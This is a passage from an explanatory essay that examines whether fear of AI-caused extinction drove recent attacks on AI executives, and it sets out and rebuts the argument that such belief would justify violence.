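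The rate that two cases represent depends on the comparison group. The Politico poll suggests that about 40 million American adults think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and two people out of 40 million is one in 20 million. But Kirchner was one of the two founders of a very small organisation, and Moreno-Gama had spent time in the online spaces of both protest groups. The rate would be thousands of times higher among the few thousand people who might plausibly take part in such groups.

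## Did belief in doom cause these acts?

A higher rate of violence among campaigners doesn't show that their beliefs caused it. Protest groups also attract people who are angry, lonely or looking for a purpose, and some of them might have turned violent over another issue. Belief in doom helped to cause an attack only if the attack would have been less likely without it. Nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without the belief, so the evidence has to come from what he said, what else was going wrong in his life, and how other people with the same belief behave.

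### The case against talk of extinction

After Kirchner disappeared, Weiss-Blatt wrote *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* for Techdirt. The article makes her fullest case that apocalyptic talk can radicalise people, leading them to accept or use violence for a cause.

Her best evidence is what Kirchner said. On a podcast in October 2024, he said Stop AI's members didn't care about their criminal records, because a record wouldn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". He also called preventing the deaths of loved ones and of all humanity "the primary emotional thing driving us". So his belief had already weakened one ordinary reason for obeying the law. But the crime he had in mind then was blocking a company's doors.

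He later grew frustrated that the campaign was moving too slowly, according to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*. Some of his last words to the colleague he allegedly assaulted were that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who knew him, thinks people can hold an apocalyptic view of AI and still commit to nonviolence. But Torres added that "the mindset does incline people toward thinking, Well, maybe any measure might be justifiable".

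Stop AI's other founder, Reichstadter, wrote in September 2024 that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". A year later he went on hunger strike. The two men shared a belief, a group and a history of arrests, but only one of them allegedly threatened to kill people. So the belief can't be the whole explanation, although it may be part of it.

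Weiss-Blatt also deserves credit for anticipating trouble. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a long bombing campaign against modern technology. But Lubrano (2025) also warned, about six months before Kirchner vanished, that opposition to technology could become a major driver of political violence, and he meant a much broader hostility than fear of extinction. Events fit both warnings, so we can't tell from them whether fear of extinction or this broader hostility is the right explanation.

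The evidence about Moreno-Gama is more direct. Besides the document that officials attribute to him, he told journalists before the attack that AI would probably end the human race, according to *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026). Goldman also links him to a message posted on PauseAI's server in December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Before the attack, a reader could have taken this as a call to join a protest, though it sounds ominous now.

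If prosecutors are right about what he did and wrote, fear of extinction probably helped determine whom he attacked. It is harder to tell whether, without that fear, he would have attacked someone else or no one. If he would have attacked someone else, the belief made AI executives less safe without increasing total violence. Weiss-Blatt's argument depends on the stronger claim that the belief led someone who would otherwise have been peaceful to attack.

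### Who should answer for the rhetoric?

Two days after the firebombing, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes his post. Inciting violence usually means urging it, and neither Yudkowsky nor PauseAI had urged anyone to attack Altman.

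A weaker charge is stochastic terrorism, which means speech that doesn't call for violence but makes it likely that someone in a large audience will commit it, though the speaker can't know who. Weiss-Blatt makes a similar argument when she says that "it only takes one brainwashed individual to cross the line".

This charge applies to true warnings as well as false ones. A journalist who reveals that a company poisoned a river also gives some unstable reader a target. If the small chance of an attack were enough to condemn her, nobody could report a serious danger without blame. People who make the charge therefore need to show more, for example that the speaker exaggerated the danger or portrayed particular people as murderers.

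Some of Stop AI's language did describe people as murderers. The group accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth", and Reichstadter said of the company, "These people want to see you dead." This goes well beyond predicting that AI might kill everyone, because it says the people building it intend to kill. The difference may matter because *Who Supports Political Violence* found that feeling unjustly victimised is central to support for violence, whether or not the person really is a victim. A listener is more likely to feel that way if she thinks someone is trying to kill her than if she thinks engineers are making a terrible mistake. But the survey did not test messages about AI, and even a carefully worded forecast implies that certain people are endangering everyone else.

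Another reply to Krishnan is that AI executives say similar things. Abrams points out that Altman told a Senate subcommittee his worst fears were that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". She thinks companies should be open about risks but should match dire warnings with careful development, which competition prevents. A frightened person could therefore have learned to fear extinction from the executives he came to blame, though nobody has shown that this happened to Moreno-Gama.

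Confident predictions of success may do harm too. Combs (2026) writes in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Telling a worker that AI will certainly take her job implies that ordinary politics is useless, as does telling a pessimist that nobody will stop superintelligence.

People at OpenAI disagreed about how to respond. Altman wrote on the day of the attack that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", and said he empathised with people who dislike technology. Duffy reports that Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible" and said that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and to suggesting they shouldn't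 voice their concerns, but softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in quieter critics, so Lehane's claim should be examined carefully, though that interest doesn't make it false.

Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes "as justification for extreme action". These views are consistent, because a speaker can contribute to a violent act without having done anything wrong, just as a doctor's honest diagnosis can contribute to a patient's suicide. To blame the people who give the warnings, Weiss-Blatt has to argue that the warnings are false or reckless, as well as influential. She does think they are misleading, so part of the disagreement over blame is about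 how dangerous AI is.

### Mental illness and personal crisis

Yudkowsky instead points to how common mental illness is in any large group. If one adult in 4,000 has a first episode of psychosis each year, that would be about 10,000 people a year among the 40 million or so Americans who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Nearly all of them would never attack anyone, but a few might, and some of those would have delusions about whatever was frightening people at the time.

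This explanation fits Moreno-Gama's case if his lawyer is right that he had acute psychosis. The belief could still have mattered, because the same illness might have produced a harmless delusion in someone who had never heard that AI executives were endangering the world. But the base rate shows that a pessimist could commit an attack even if pessimism makes nobody more violent.

Kirchner has no publicly known diagnosis, but he was under great strain. After moving from Seattle he spent four months in a homeless shelter, and he worked as a delivery driver. On the day he disappeared he was due in court over Stop AI's protests, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest when he didn't appear. Some former colleagues told *The Atlantic* that they were more worried about his health than about public safety. "He had the weight of the world on his shoulders," said Wynd Kaufmyn, one of his co-defendants.

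He was in court because of protests he had joined out of fear of extinction, so if legal trouble helped to bring on the crisis, the belief contributed to it indirectly. Research on radicalisation also suggests that ideas and personal troubles act together.

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinion from radical action, and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who excuse violence for it, to those who feel personally obliged to use violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. Most people with extreme opinions never act on them. Someone can join in violence out of loyalty to friends or for excitement, and only later adopt the beliefs that justify it.

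About 1% of Americans support murder for partisan reasons, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025). That is more than two million adults, and only a minute fraction of them ever kill anyone. The level of support depends heavily on how the question is worded. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* reports a Gallup survey in which 16% said that violence for a political goal is sometimes acceptable.

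Maese and Ritter found that people under 30 were more likely than older adults to accept political violence, and that acceptance was associated with feelings of isolation. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence*, a reanalysis of research from 1995 to 2025, also found that support was highest among young adults. In two experiments, one in the United States and one in India, young people responded far more than others to attempts to raise or lower their support for violence. These findings give some backing to Weiss-Blatt's worry about "young, anxious followers", and some hope that a peaceful message can reach them too.

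But a survey of opinions can miss something important about attackers, because the people who approve of violence may differ from the people who commit it. The reanalysis found little connection between gender and support for violence, while research on people who carry out violence finds a stronger one.

Feeling ignored may matter as much as fear. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes a study in which anger was associated with support for antisocial political behaviour, including violence, among people who thought officials didn't care about their opinions. If the same holds for AI, a pessimist who has lost faith in politics is more worrying than one with the same p(doom) who thinks lawmakers are listening. Kirchner's reported impatience with protest fits this pattern, though one case can't confirm it.

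### Attacks on technology for other reasons

People attacked technology and its makers long before anyone spoke of p(doom). *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes recent attacks in Europe claimed by anarchists. One group set fire to a data centre construction site in France, citing surveillance and the war in Gaza. Another cut power to 45,000 homes in Berlin, partly to protest AI's electricity use. In the United States, Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

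None of these grievances depends on superintelligence, so executives like Altman might face some violence even if nobody feared extinction. The sociologist Doug McAdam gave a more general reason to expect violence. He said AI is a huge issue that people are "just diffusely afraid of", and that it is "not unusual" for such movements to produce a radical flank, a faction with more extreme tactics or demands. On this view, a movement's size and intensity may matter more than its members' exact beliefs. But intensity and belief are hard to separate, because expecting extinction could make a movement more intense.

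Lubrano partly supports both sides. He says anti-technology extremists share a "pervasive sense of apocalyptic urgency", which is close to what Weiss-Blatt fears. But he also thinks most critics of technology are peaceful. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he calls the attack on Altman one more step in a long, quiet rise in anti-technology violence.

But putting all these attacks in one category can hide important differences. Lubrano's extremists typically see technology as a single "mega-machine" that they must destroy, whereas AI pessimists usually object to one kind of machine, and many would welcome other new technology. An anarchist who burns a power cable and a man who allegedly attacks an executive over fears of extinction may share little except a dislike of AI companies.

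Abrams makes a similar distinction in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. Some extremists' goal is to destroy AI or all industrial technology. For others, such as eco-fascists, hostility to technology is only part of a wider ideology. Abrams also cites a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults.

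That association is the closest thing in this debate to a direct test, but it has several possible explanations. Fear of technology may lead people to support violence, or distrust of government or a tendency to see the world as hostile may lead to both the fear and the support. Fear of technology is also much broader than belief in extinction, and the study measured support for violence rather than violent behavior.

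Distrust of the federal government and AI companies is widespread. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) reports that only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time in 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. She argues that when people lose faith in the system, some of them can come to see violence as the only answer.

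In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) suggests why such anger might fall on particular people. When an automated system replaces a worker or denies someone a benefit, often nobody can say who made the decision. He calls this an "accountability gap" and suggests that people may turn their anger on whoever is most visible, such as a famous executive or a local politician. The idea works less well for fear of extinction, because someone who thinks superhuman AI will kill everyone can already name the companies trying to build it.

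Veilleux-Lepage recognises that his explanation covers far too many people. Hundreds of millions have economic or political grievances connected with AI, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. He replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. The same objection applies to blaming belief in doom, and critics of pessimism can give the same reply. But a condition that millions of peaceful people share is little help in predicting which of them will become dangerous. His framework is also theoretical, and he says he has not tested it against a representative set of cases.

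### How much can one attack show?

A single attack is weak evidence that fearing extinction makes people violent, though some people treated the firebombing as proof of what critics had been saying. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who fear extinction would carry out an average of 0.5 attacks over some period if the belief had no influence on them, because a few would be violent anyway, and 1.5 if it made them more violent. Suppose also that the attacks are independent of each other and that the actual number depends on chance.

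| Attacks in the period | Chance if the belief has no influence | Chance if it triples the average | How many times likelier with the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 22.3% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 30.3% | 33.5% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 25.1% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 12.6% | 9.9 |

If the belief triples the average number of attacks from 0.5 to 1.5, exactly one attack is only about 1.1 times more likely than if the belief has no effect, because one is equally far from both averages. Someone who initially gave this influence a 50% chance should raise that to about 52% after one attack, or to about 77% after two. The result therefore depends heavily on whether Kirchner's alleged assault, which was over money, counts as an attack.

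The result also depends on the average number of attacks assumed in each case. If pessimists would carry out an average of 0.1 attacks without the belief's influence and 1.1 with it, exactly one attack would be about four times likelier with the influence. Weiss-Blatt could reasonably say that attacks on AI executives were almost unknown before people began to predict extinction. Lubrano could reply that attacks on scientists and executives have happened for decades, and that researchers have mislabelled many of them. He says there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, so nobody can say with much confidence what the average would be without the belief's influence.

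Counting attacks also leaves out what the attackers say. The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama are better evidence of the belief's influence than the attack itself, since an attacker with a private grudge would be less likely to write about extinction. But they are not conclusive, because someone who wants to hurt a person for other reasons may prefer to believe he is saving the world.

### What evidence would settle the question?

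In Moreno-Gama's case, the order of events matters most. If he spent most of his two years on PauseAI's server worried but peaceful, and began to think about violence only when he became ill, the illness would look decisive. If he was already planning an attack while he was well, the belief would look more important. Messages or diaries that named targets unconnected with AI would suggest that he was looking for someone to attack. A trial might reveal some of this, but the jury would decide whether he did it and what he intended, not whether he would have been peaceful if he had never heard of superintelligence.

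To learn about pessimists in general, researchers would need the database that Lubrano wants, in which people with no stake in the argument record each attacker's motives. If one explanation implied an average of 0.5 attacks a year and the other 1.5, it would typically take five to seven years of data to make one 20 times likelier than the other. Credible threats are more common than attacks, so including them would give an answer sooner.

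Researchers could also compare AI protest groups with groups that use similar tactics against dangers short of extinction, such as opponents of data centres. More violence in the AI groups, among members of similar age and mental health, would support Weiss-Blatt. Another test could use the wave of publicity after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. If belief in doom drives violence, attacks and threats should have risen more afterwards among people who cite extinction than among people who cite jobs, electricity or water. Researchers would still have to check that the attackers feared extinction before they turned violent, and didn't just pick up the explanation from the news.

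## Does believing in doom commit a person to violence?

Some critics think AI pessimists would support violence if they meant what they said. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, one wrote that anyone who expects Altman to help bring about extinction must think assassination "clearly justified". Another told pessimists to have "the courage of your convictions". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these posts in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and called them a trap, because pessimists who support violence are treated as a danger to be stopped and those who reject it are ignored on the grounds that they can't really believe their forecast.

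### From extinction to violence in four steps

Written out in full, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. If AI development stays on its present course, it will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. The greater a harm is, the more drastic the measures that can be justified to prevent it.
3. Lawful attempts to change course are failing.
4. So violence against the people who build AI is justified.

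Most AI researchers would reject the first step, since their median estimate of the risk is about 10%. But even if doom were near-certain, that would help the argument less than it seems to, because an act is worth only as much as it changes the outcome. Someone who expects catastrophe because many companies and several governments want powerful AI should expect an attack on any one of them to change very little.

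The second step holds only if the extreme measure would reduce the danger. A patient with a deadly cancer may accept a treatment that would be reckless for a cold, but only if it treats cancer. Soares wrote on Twitter that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." High stakes also make mistakes worse. If an attack led governments to trust the pessimists less, and a treaty failed as a result, then the greater the danger, the more harm the attack would have done.

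As for the third step, Congress had passed no law to limit superhuman AI by late November 2026. But by then the heads of leading companies had asked for limits on their own industry, and nearly half of Americans in one poll favoured a pause. Yudkowsky described a smaller success in April. He had told politicians who were proposing a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from another country. They later added a limit on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he thought he might have influenced this. Progress has been slow, but that doesn't prove that lawful means can't work.

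The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because they don't establish that an attack would work or be morally permissible.

Critics sometimes fill this gap with an analogy to self-defence. Most people think a bystander may use force against a gunman who is about to shoot into a crowd. The law usually allows this only when the threat is immediate and nothing else would stop it, because then no one has time to check the bystander's judgement. Stopping the gunman also stops the shooting. But the danger from AI has been in dispute for years, which gives courts, voters and legislators time to examine it, and other AI companies would carry on if one executive disappeared.

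### Why an attack would not stop AI

Yudkowsky published his fullest answer to these critics, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, on 13 April 2026, three days after the firebombing. He argues that a ban on superintelligence has to be worldwide, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Driving an AI company out of a city would not protect that city. If Iceland alone allowed the most dangerous work, companies could build the fatal system there.

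He compares this with more familiar dangers. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would usually let them and the company decide. Cigarette smoke also harms people nearby, so different cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. A product that kills people on the other side of the world would need to be regulated by treaty.

No single person could stop AI development, either. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. Rival companies would buy the chips Google no longer wanted, since Nvidia, the main manufacturer, can't meet demand. Yudkowsky makes the same point about individual scientists, who he says are all looking for pieces of one puzzle. If one never found hers, somebody else would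 find a different piece a few months later.

In many campaigns, a small success does a small amount of good. Blocking one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves the world very slightly cooler. But Yudkowsky says shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only a little later. He says it also wouldn't delay the end by 5%, because much of the research has to happen in sequence and its speed isn't proportional to the number of people doing it.

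Yudkowsky argues that desperation doesn't make violence any more effective. He imagines a parent who thinks her child has terminal cancer, and asks how sure she would have to be before she started killing puppies. Her certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He thinks people who expect a terrible act to help are treating its wickedness as evidence that it will work.

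One commenter thought the example would not persuade anyone tempted by violence. Whoever threw the firebomb probably reasoned that Altman was speeding up the race and that removing him would buy time. The commenter suggested a better comparison would be a parent who attacks smokers. Smoking does cause cancer, but attacking smokers would do nothing for her child. This comparison is more useful because it starts from a true premise, that executives have some influence over AI, and shows why it doesn't follow that attacking them would help.

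Yudkowsky also gives the example of nuclear weapons. In 1945, many people feared that if every country got them, someone would eventually use them. These people spent years building an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite hating each other. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove how strongly they believed in the danger, because that would have left every government with the same reasons to want a bomb.

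### Force that people can foresee and avoid

A ban would itself rest on force, as Yudkowsky admits. He opens the essay with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. A person who refuses to pay is fined, then jailed for not paying the fine, and may be shot for trying to escape. Yudkowsky wants governments to gather the specialised chips used for the largest AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and somebody would have to stop anyone who refused.

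He thinks lawful force differs from a private attack because it is predictable and avoidable. Someone who pays her taxes knows that the police won't shoot her for tax evasion. She can learn the rules of the few governments she lives under, such as her city, state and country, but not those of every stranger who might decide she deserves to die. An executive could avoid force under a ban by obeying it, but if he gave in to one violent stranger's demands, another stranger with different demands might still attack him.

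Yudkowsky applied the distinction to Altman by name. He wanted Altman to face the same law against building superintelligence as everyone else, and to fear no other violence, "nor fire in the night".

The distinction shows why calling for a law is different from calling for an attack, but not that a ban on superintelligence would be a good law. Predictable force can still be unjust. Yudkowsky's example is a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest and gets little in return. A critic can reply that all law is violence in the end, but by that standard everyone who supports a speed limit is calling for violence against drivers.

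### What the *TIME* article said about airstrikes

Critics often say that Yudkowsky has endorsed violence, citing his statement in a 2023 *TIME* article that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant this as a last resort for enforcing an international ban, as discussed earlier under nuclear risk.

Opponents often quote Yudkowsky as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase that isn't in the article and that he calls a fabricated quotation. He says that when he objects, people tell him the difference isn't important, and he replies that it must be if it is worth lying about. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspected that some of these people were misremembering what they had read. That mistake would be easy to make. Futurism, for example, quoted the sentence accurately, but the web address of its article included the words "bomb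 datacenters".

The paraphrase correctly describes an airstrike on a data centre as bombing it, but omits that governments would carry out the strike to enforce a ban. Without that detail, a reader could easily think that Yudkowsky approved of individuals attacking data centres in their own country.

Yudkowsky is also misquoted as proposing to "nuke" data centres, which his article did not do. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is closer to the article, because he did treat extinction by AI as worse than a full nuclear exchange.

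The nuclear charge does have some basis. On a podcast shortly before the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky wondered aloud how the world could reach a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. He later withdrew the remark. In 2026 he wrote that there was "absolutely no reason to nuke a noncompliant datacenter", and praised the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

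He gives two main reasons for having mentioned airstrikes. One is that a treaty nobody will enforce isn't a real treaty, and the other is that countries need to know in advance what will provoke an attack. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, he would want the great powers to tell it plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the building if it stayed open. He says vague diplomatic language helped start the Second World War by leading Hitler to doubt that Britain would defend Poland. A commenter disputed this, saying Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. If that is right, plain words may not be enough, because a leader can hear a clear threat and still not believe it.

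The legality of such a strike is also doubtful. A treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it, and this strike would hit a country that hadn't signed. The United Nations Charter generally allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that a strike on a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary. It would be lawful in his sense if that country knew the rule and could avoid attack by following it, but many international lawyers would probably still call it illegal.

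*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, commits members to a process for settling disputes. The process is meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions", the draft's term for the use of force. Since only members commit to it, it may do little for a country that never joined.

### Would violence be acceptable if it worked?

Most of Yudkowsky's April essay argues that violence would fail. One objection is that pessimists who reject violence only because it doesn't work would have to accept it if it did. One critic told Yudkowsky that his only logical reason for avoiding "smaller forms of violence" was that they would be ineffective.

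Arguing that violence would fail does not commit a person to using it if it would work. According to a commenter on his essay, when people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it were practical, he answered that he hadn't said it would be. He then linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which he wrote in 2008.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives a moral reason for following rules against violence. He thinks evolution has made people seek power while sincerely believing that they are acting for everyone's good. For example, a revolutionary thinks the tribe would be better off with him in charge, then becomes as corrupt as the ruler he replaced. The feeling that a terrible act would serve the common good is therefore weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky calls this problem "corrupted hardware". He proposes a rule against murdering people even for the good of the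 tribe, because the tribe is better off if people follow it.

If the rule forbade murder only when murder seems to help, a person who felt certain would say the rule didn't apply to her because her murder really would help.

Philosophers often test such rules by imagining someone who can save five people from a runaway train by pushing one person in front of it, and who knows for certain that this will work. Yudkowsky considers replying that no one could be that certain, but calls the reply a dodge, because people may actually face such choices. The reply is much stronger when applied to violence over AI. An attacker would have to know that the forecast is right, that her victim matters to the outcome, that nobody will take the victim's place, and that the public reaction won't strengthen the companies. If she is wrong about any of these, she will hurt someone without doing any good.

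One commenter asked whether the rule still holds when vast numbers of lives are at stake. Another answered that this makes it even more important not to rely on a judgement that may be corrupted. This reverses the critics' second premise by making higher stakes a reason for more caution. A third commenter said that Yudkowsky blamed human failings too much, since even a perfectly unbiased person would struggle to predict the distant results of a drastic act.

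Yudkowsky has argued that a person can't escape the rule by allowing for her own bias and redoing the calculation, because the same mind does both calculations. Someone who has talked herself into an attack can also talk herself into believing that she has corrected for her errors. He has also noticed that people who think they have outgrown moral rules nearly always want looser ones.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the rule is right in itself. He would not want it for a society of artificial minds whose estimates were reliable, and he isn't sure that any such rule should bind people in every situation. His hard case is from 1944, when Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry to destroy a shipment of heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, killing 18 people. He could not bring himself to condemn them, though he thought Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. The saboteurs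 were fighting a declared war alongside Allied governments, which is very different from a private citizen deciding alone whom to attack. But his rule does leave room for exceptions, and someone might try to find one.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote that political violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and that this also applies to threatening it or hinting at it. He exempts only the force that states use to enforce the law. He thinks pessimists spend so much time discussing whether violence works because nearly everyone already agrees that attacking people is immoral.

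Even if it is correct, a long practical argument against violence can make listeners uneasy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's April essay pointed out that most people expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong, and that someone who reasons about it at length sounds as though they might one day conclude otherwise. The commenter suspected that ordinary morality holds even in extreme situations, because people most need to trust each other when the world is in danger, but wasn't sure this could be proved.

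Readers of *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* objected that states were founded on violence and that removing a corrupt one may require more. "Never" is hard to defend for every case in history, including armed resistance to a dictator, but it is much easier to defend when the targets do legal work in a country where their opponents can vote, sue, strike and publish.

### Isn't any delay worth having?

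Pessimists want a pause partly to gain time, so it seems inconsistent for them to say that slowing one company achieves nothing. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* made this point about lawful action, writing that if Google closed its AI laboratory while in the lead, the world might gain months to pass laws or solve alignment. Local restrictions could also add up and encourage other places to copy them.

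The commenter is right that Yudkowsky overstates his case against local efforts. Another reader asked him to separate the claim that violence doesn't help at all from the claim that it does worse than peaceful action. The second claim is easier to defend and more likely to persuade someone who can imagine an attack helping a little.

But extra time is only useful if people can do something with it. A lawful local ban can win allies for a treaty, while an attack makes it harder for politicians to associate publicly with the treaty's supporters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty has a 10% chance of being signed and would raise the chance of survival from 2% to 60%. An attack delays AI slightly, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival. If the attack also reduces the treaty's chances from 10% to 9%, that lowers the chance of survival by nearly 0.6 points. Even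 a fall to 9.8% would outweigh the gain from the delay.

These figures assume that attacks reduce support for a movement's aims. Research on protest mostly backs that assumption, though less firmly than Yudkowsky implies. Attacks could also do harm inside the companies. One commenter argued that threats would give companies a reason to slow down, but another replied that threats would more likely weaken the companies' safety teams. Frightened managers may well listen less to employees who share some of the attacker's fears.

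### What if the law is unjust or does nothing?

Yudkowsky's distinction works best in a country with fair, stable laws. A commenter from Russia found it unintuitive because, they wrote, the authorities there make some laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish anyone they choose. People can't avoid that kind of force by obeying the law. Another commenter pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought King Charles I because he was breaking established rules. Parliament had a better claim to be defending the law than the head of state it was fighting.

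Both examples show that states don't always use force predictably, and that groups outside the government sometimes respect the law more than the government does. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He has said that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force can be right, and that one could make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

None of this justifies a lone attacker. Parliament was an established institution that debated in public and could cite written precedents. A man who decides in private that an executive must die has no such checks, and nobody else can predict what he will do. If force is wrong when it is arbitrary and unaccountable, his is among the worst kinds.

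A fair legal system may still fail to act. One reader asked Yudkowsky what should happen then, since technology companies can spend huge sums on lobbying. Another commenter replied that on Yudkowsky's view the result would be extinction, but that private violence still couldn't win because the United States and China regard AI as a military priority and would defend it. Changing the law is hard, but far easier than defeating both countries' armed forces.

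If peaceful efforts fail, that doesn't mean violence would work. A patient whose medicine has stopped working has no more reason than before to take poison. A legislature that does nothing this year may act next year, and in the meantime people can organise strikes, resign in protest, report wrongdoing, bring lawsuits, or hold sit-ins and accept arrest.

One critic, who agreed with Yudkowsky that attacks on researchers are wrong and foolish, gave several reasons why a treaty could fail too. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after agreeing to ban such weapons. Both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, but a country that believes it can win the AI race has a strong reason to cheat. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant more easily than computers scattered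 across many buildings, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a country needs.

Someone replied that North Korea conducted its first nuclear test 21 years after signing the non-proliferation treaty, so even a treaty that eventually failed may have caused a long delay. The notes to the draft treaty say that experts generally credit the non-proliferation treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons.

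Yudkowsky's own reasoning makes this objection more serious. If a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, any one of the four failures would be enough. A treaty that covered 95% of the world's chips might, like an attack on one company, only delay the disaster. But the delay could last many years instead of weeks, and governments could tighten the treaty as they found its weaknesses. Doing so would also build trust, which an attack would destroy. A pessimist can therefore think that a treaty will probably fail and still have good reason to prefer it to violence.

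### Which reasons hold whatever the forecast?

The practical reasons for rejecting violence depend on facts about companies and public opinion. An executive is just as easy to replace, and an attack on him just as unpopular, whether extinction is 10% or 99% likely. So someone who becomes more pessimistic has no new reason to change her mind about violence. She might have a reason if the industry changed, or if research showed that violence helps a cause. Anyone who rejects violence only on practical grounds therefore has to keep checking those facts, and may misjudge them when frightened.

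The moral reasons against violence are more secure. People are unreliable judges of when to break the rules, which is a reason for restraint at any p(doom) and a stronger one when more is at stake. Security guards, neighbours and children also have a claim not to be burned in a fire, and a forecast about AI doesn't weaken that claim.

Another reason against violence is that people on the other side could justify it in the same way. Mowshowitz reports that some people who want faster progress have threatened those who want to slow it down. They reason that AI could cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, said in April 2026 that an investor had called for violence against him. If a sincere belief that millions will die gave a pessimist the right to attack, it would give the same right to someone who wanted to kill her. She couldn't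 solve this by limiting the right to the side that is correct, because both sides think they are.

### Why "it might justify violence" is no evidence about AI

People could argue from the fear of AI to violence whether or not superhuman AI would be deadly, so the fact that they do is not evidence either way. Some people nonetheless argue that if people believed AI would kill everyone, they might attack its developers, so the belief must be false. Philosophers call this mistake an appeal to consequences. Yudkowsky mocks it by imagining that the laws of physics check every possible event to see whether someone could use it to argue for violence, and prevent it if so.

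Critics may be making a weaker claim, that pessimists' peaceful behaviour shows they don't believe their own forecast. That would be evidence about the pessimists, though not about AI. But someone who thinks violence is wrong or useless will stay peaceful however frightened she is, so peacefulness is a poor test of belief. Willingness to make sacrifices is a better one. A commenter on the April essay said that people expect the very frightened to make great sacrifices, and doubted that changing jobs was dramatic enough. Some pessimists have done more than change jobs, including those who went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.

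If valid reasoning leads to a monstrous conclusion, at least one of the premises must be false. A critic who is sure that attacking AI researchers is wrong can therefore be sure that the argument for violence contains a mistake. But the forecast of doom is only one of its premises. The argument also relies on the claim that greater harms justify greater measures, and on the unstated assumption that an attack would help. Both already fail for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, so the wrongness of the conclusion gives no reason to doubt the forecast as well.

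## Does violence help or harm a protest movement's cause?

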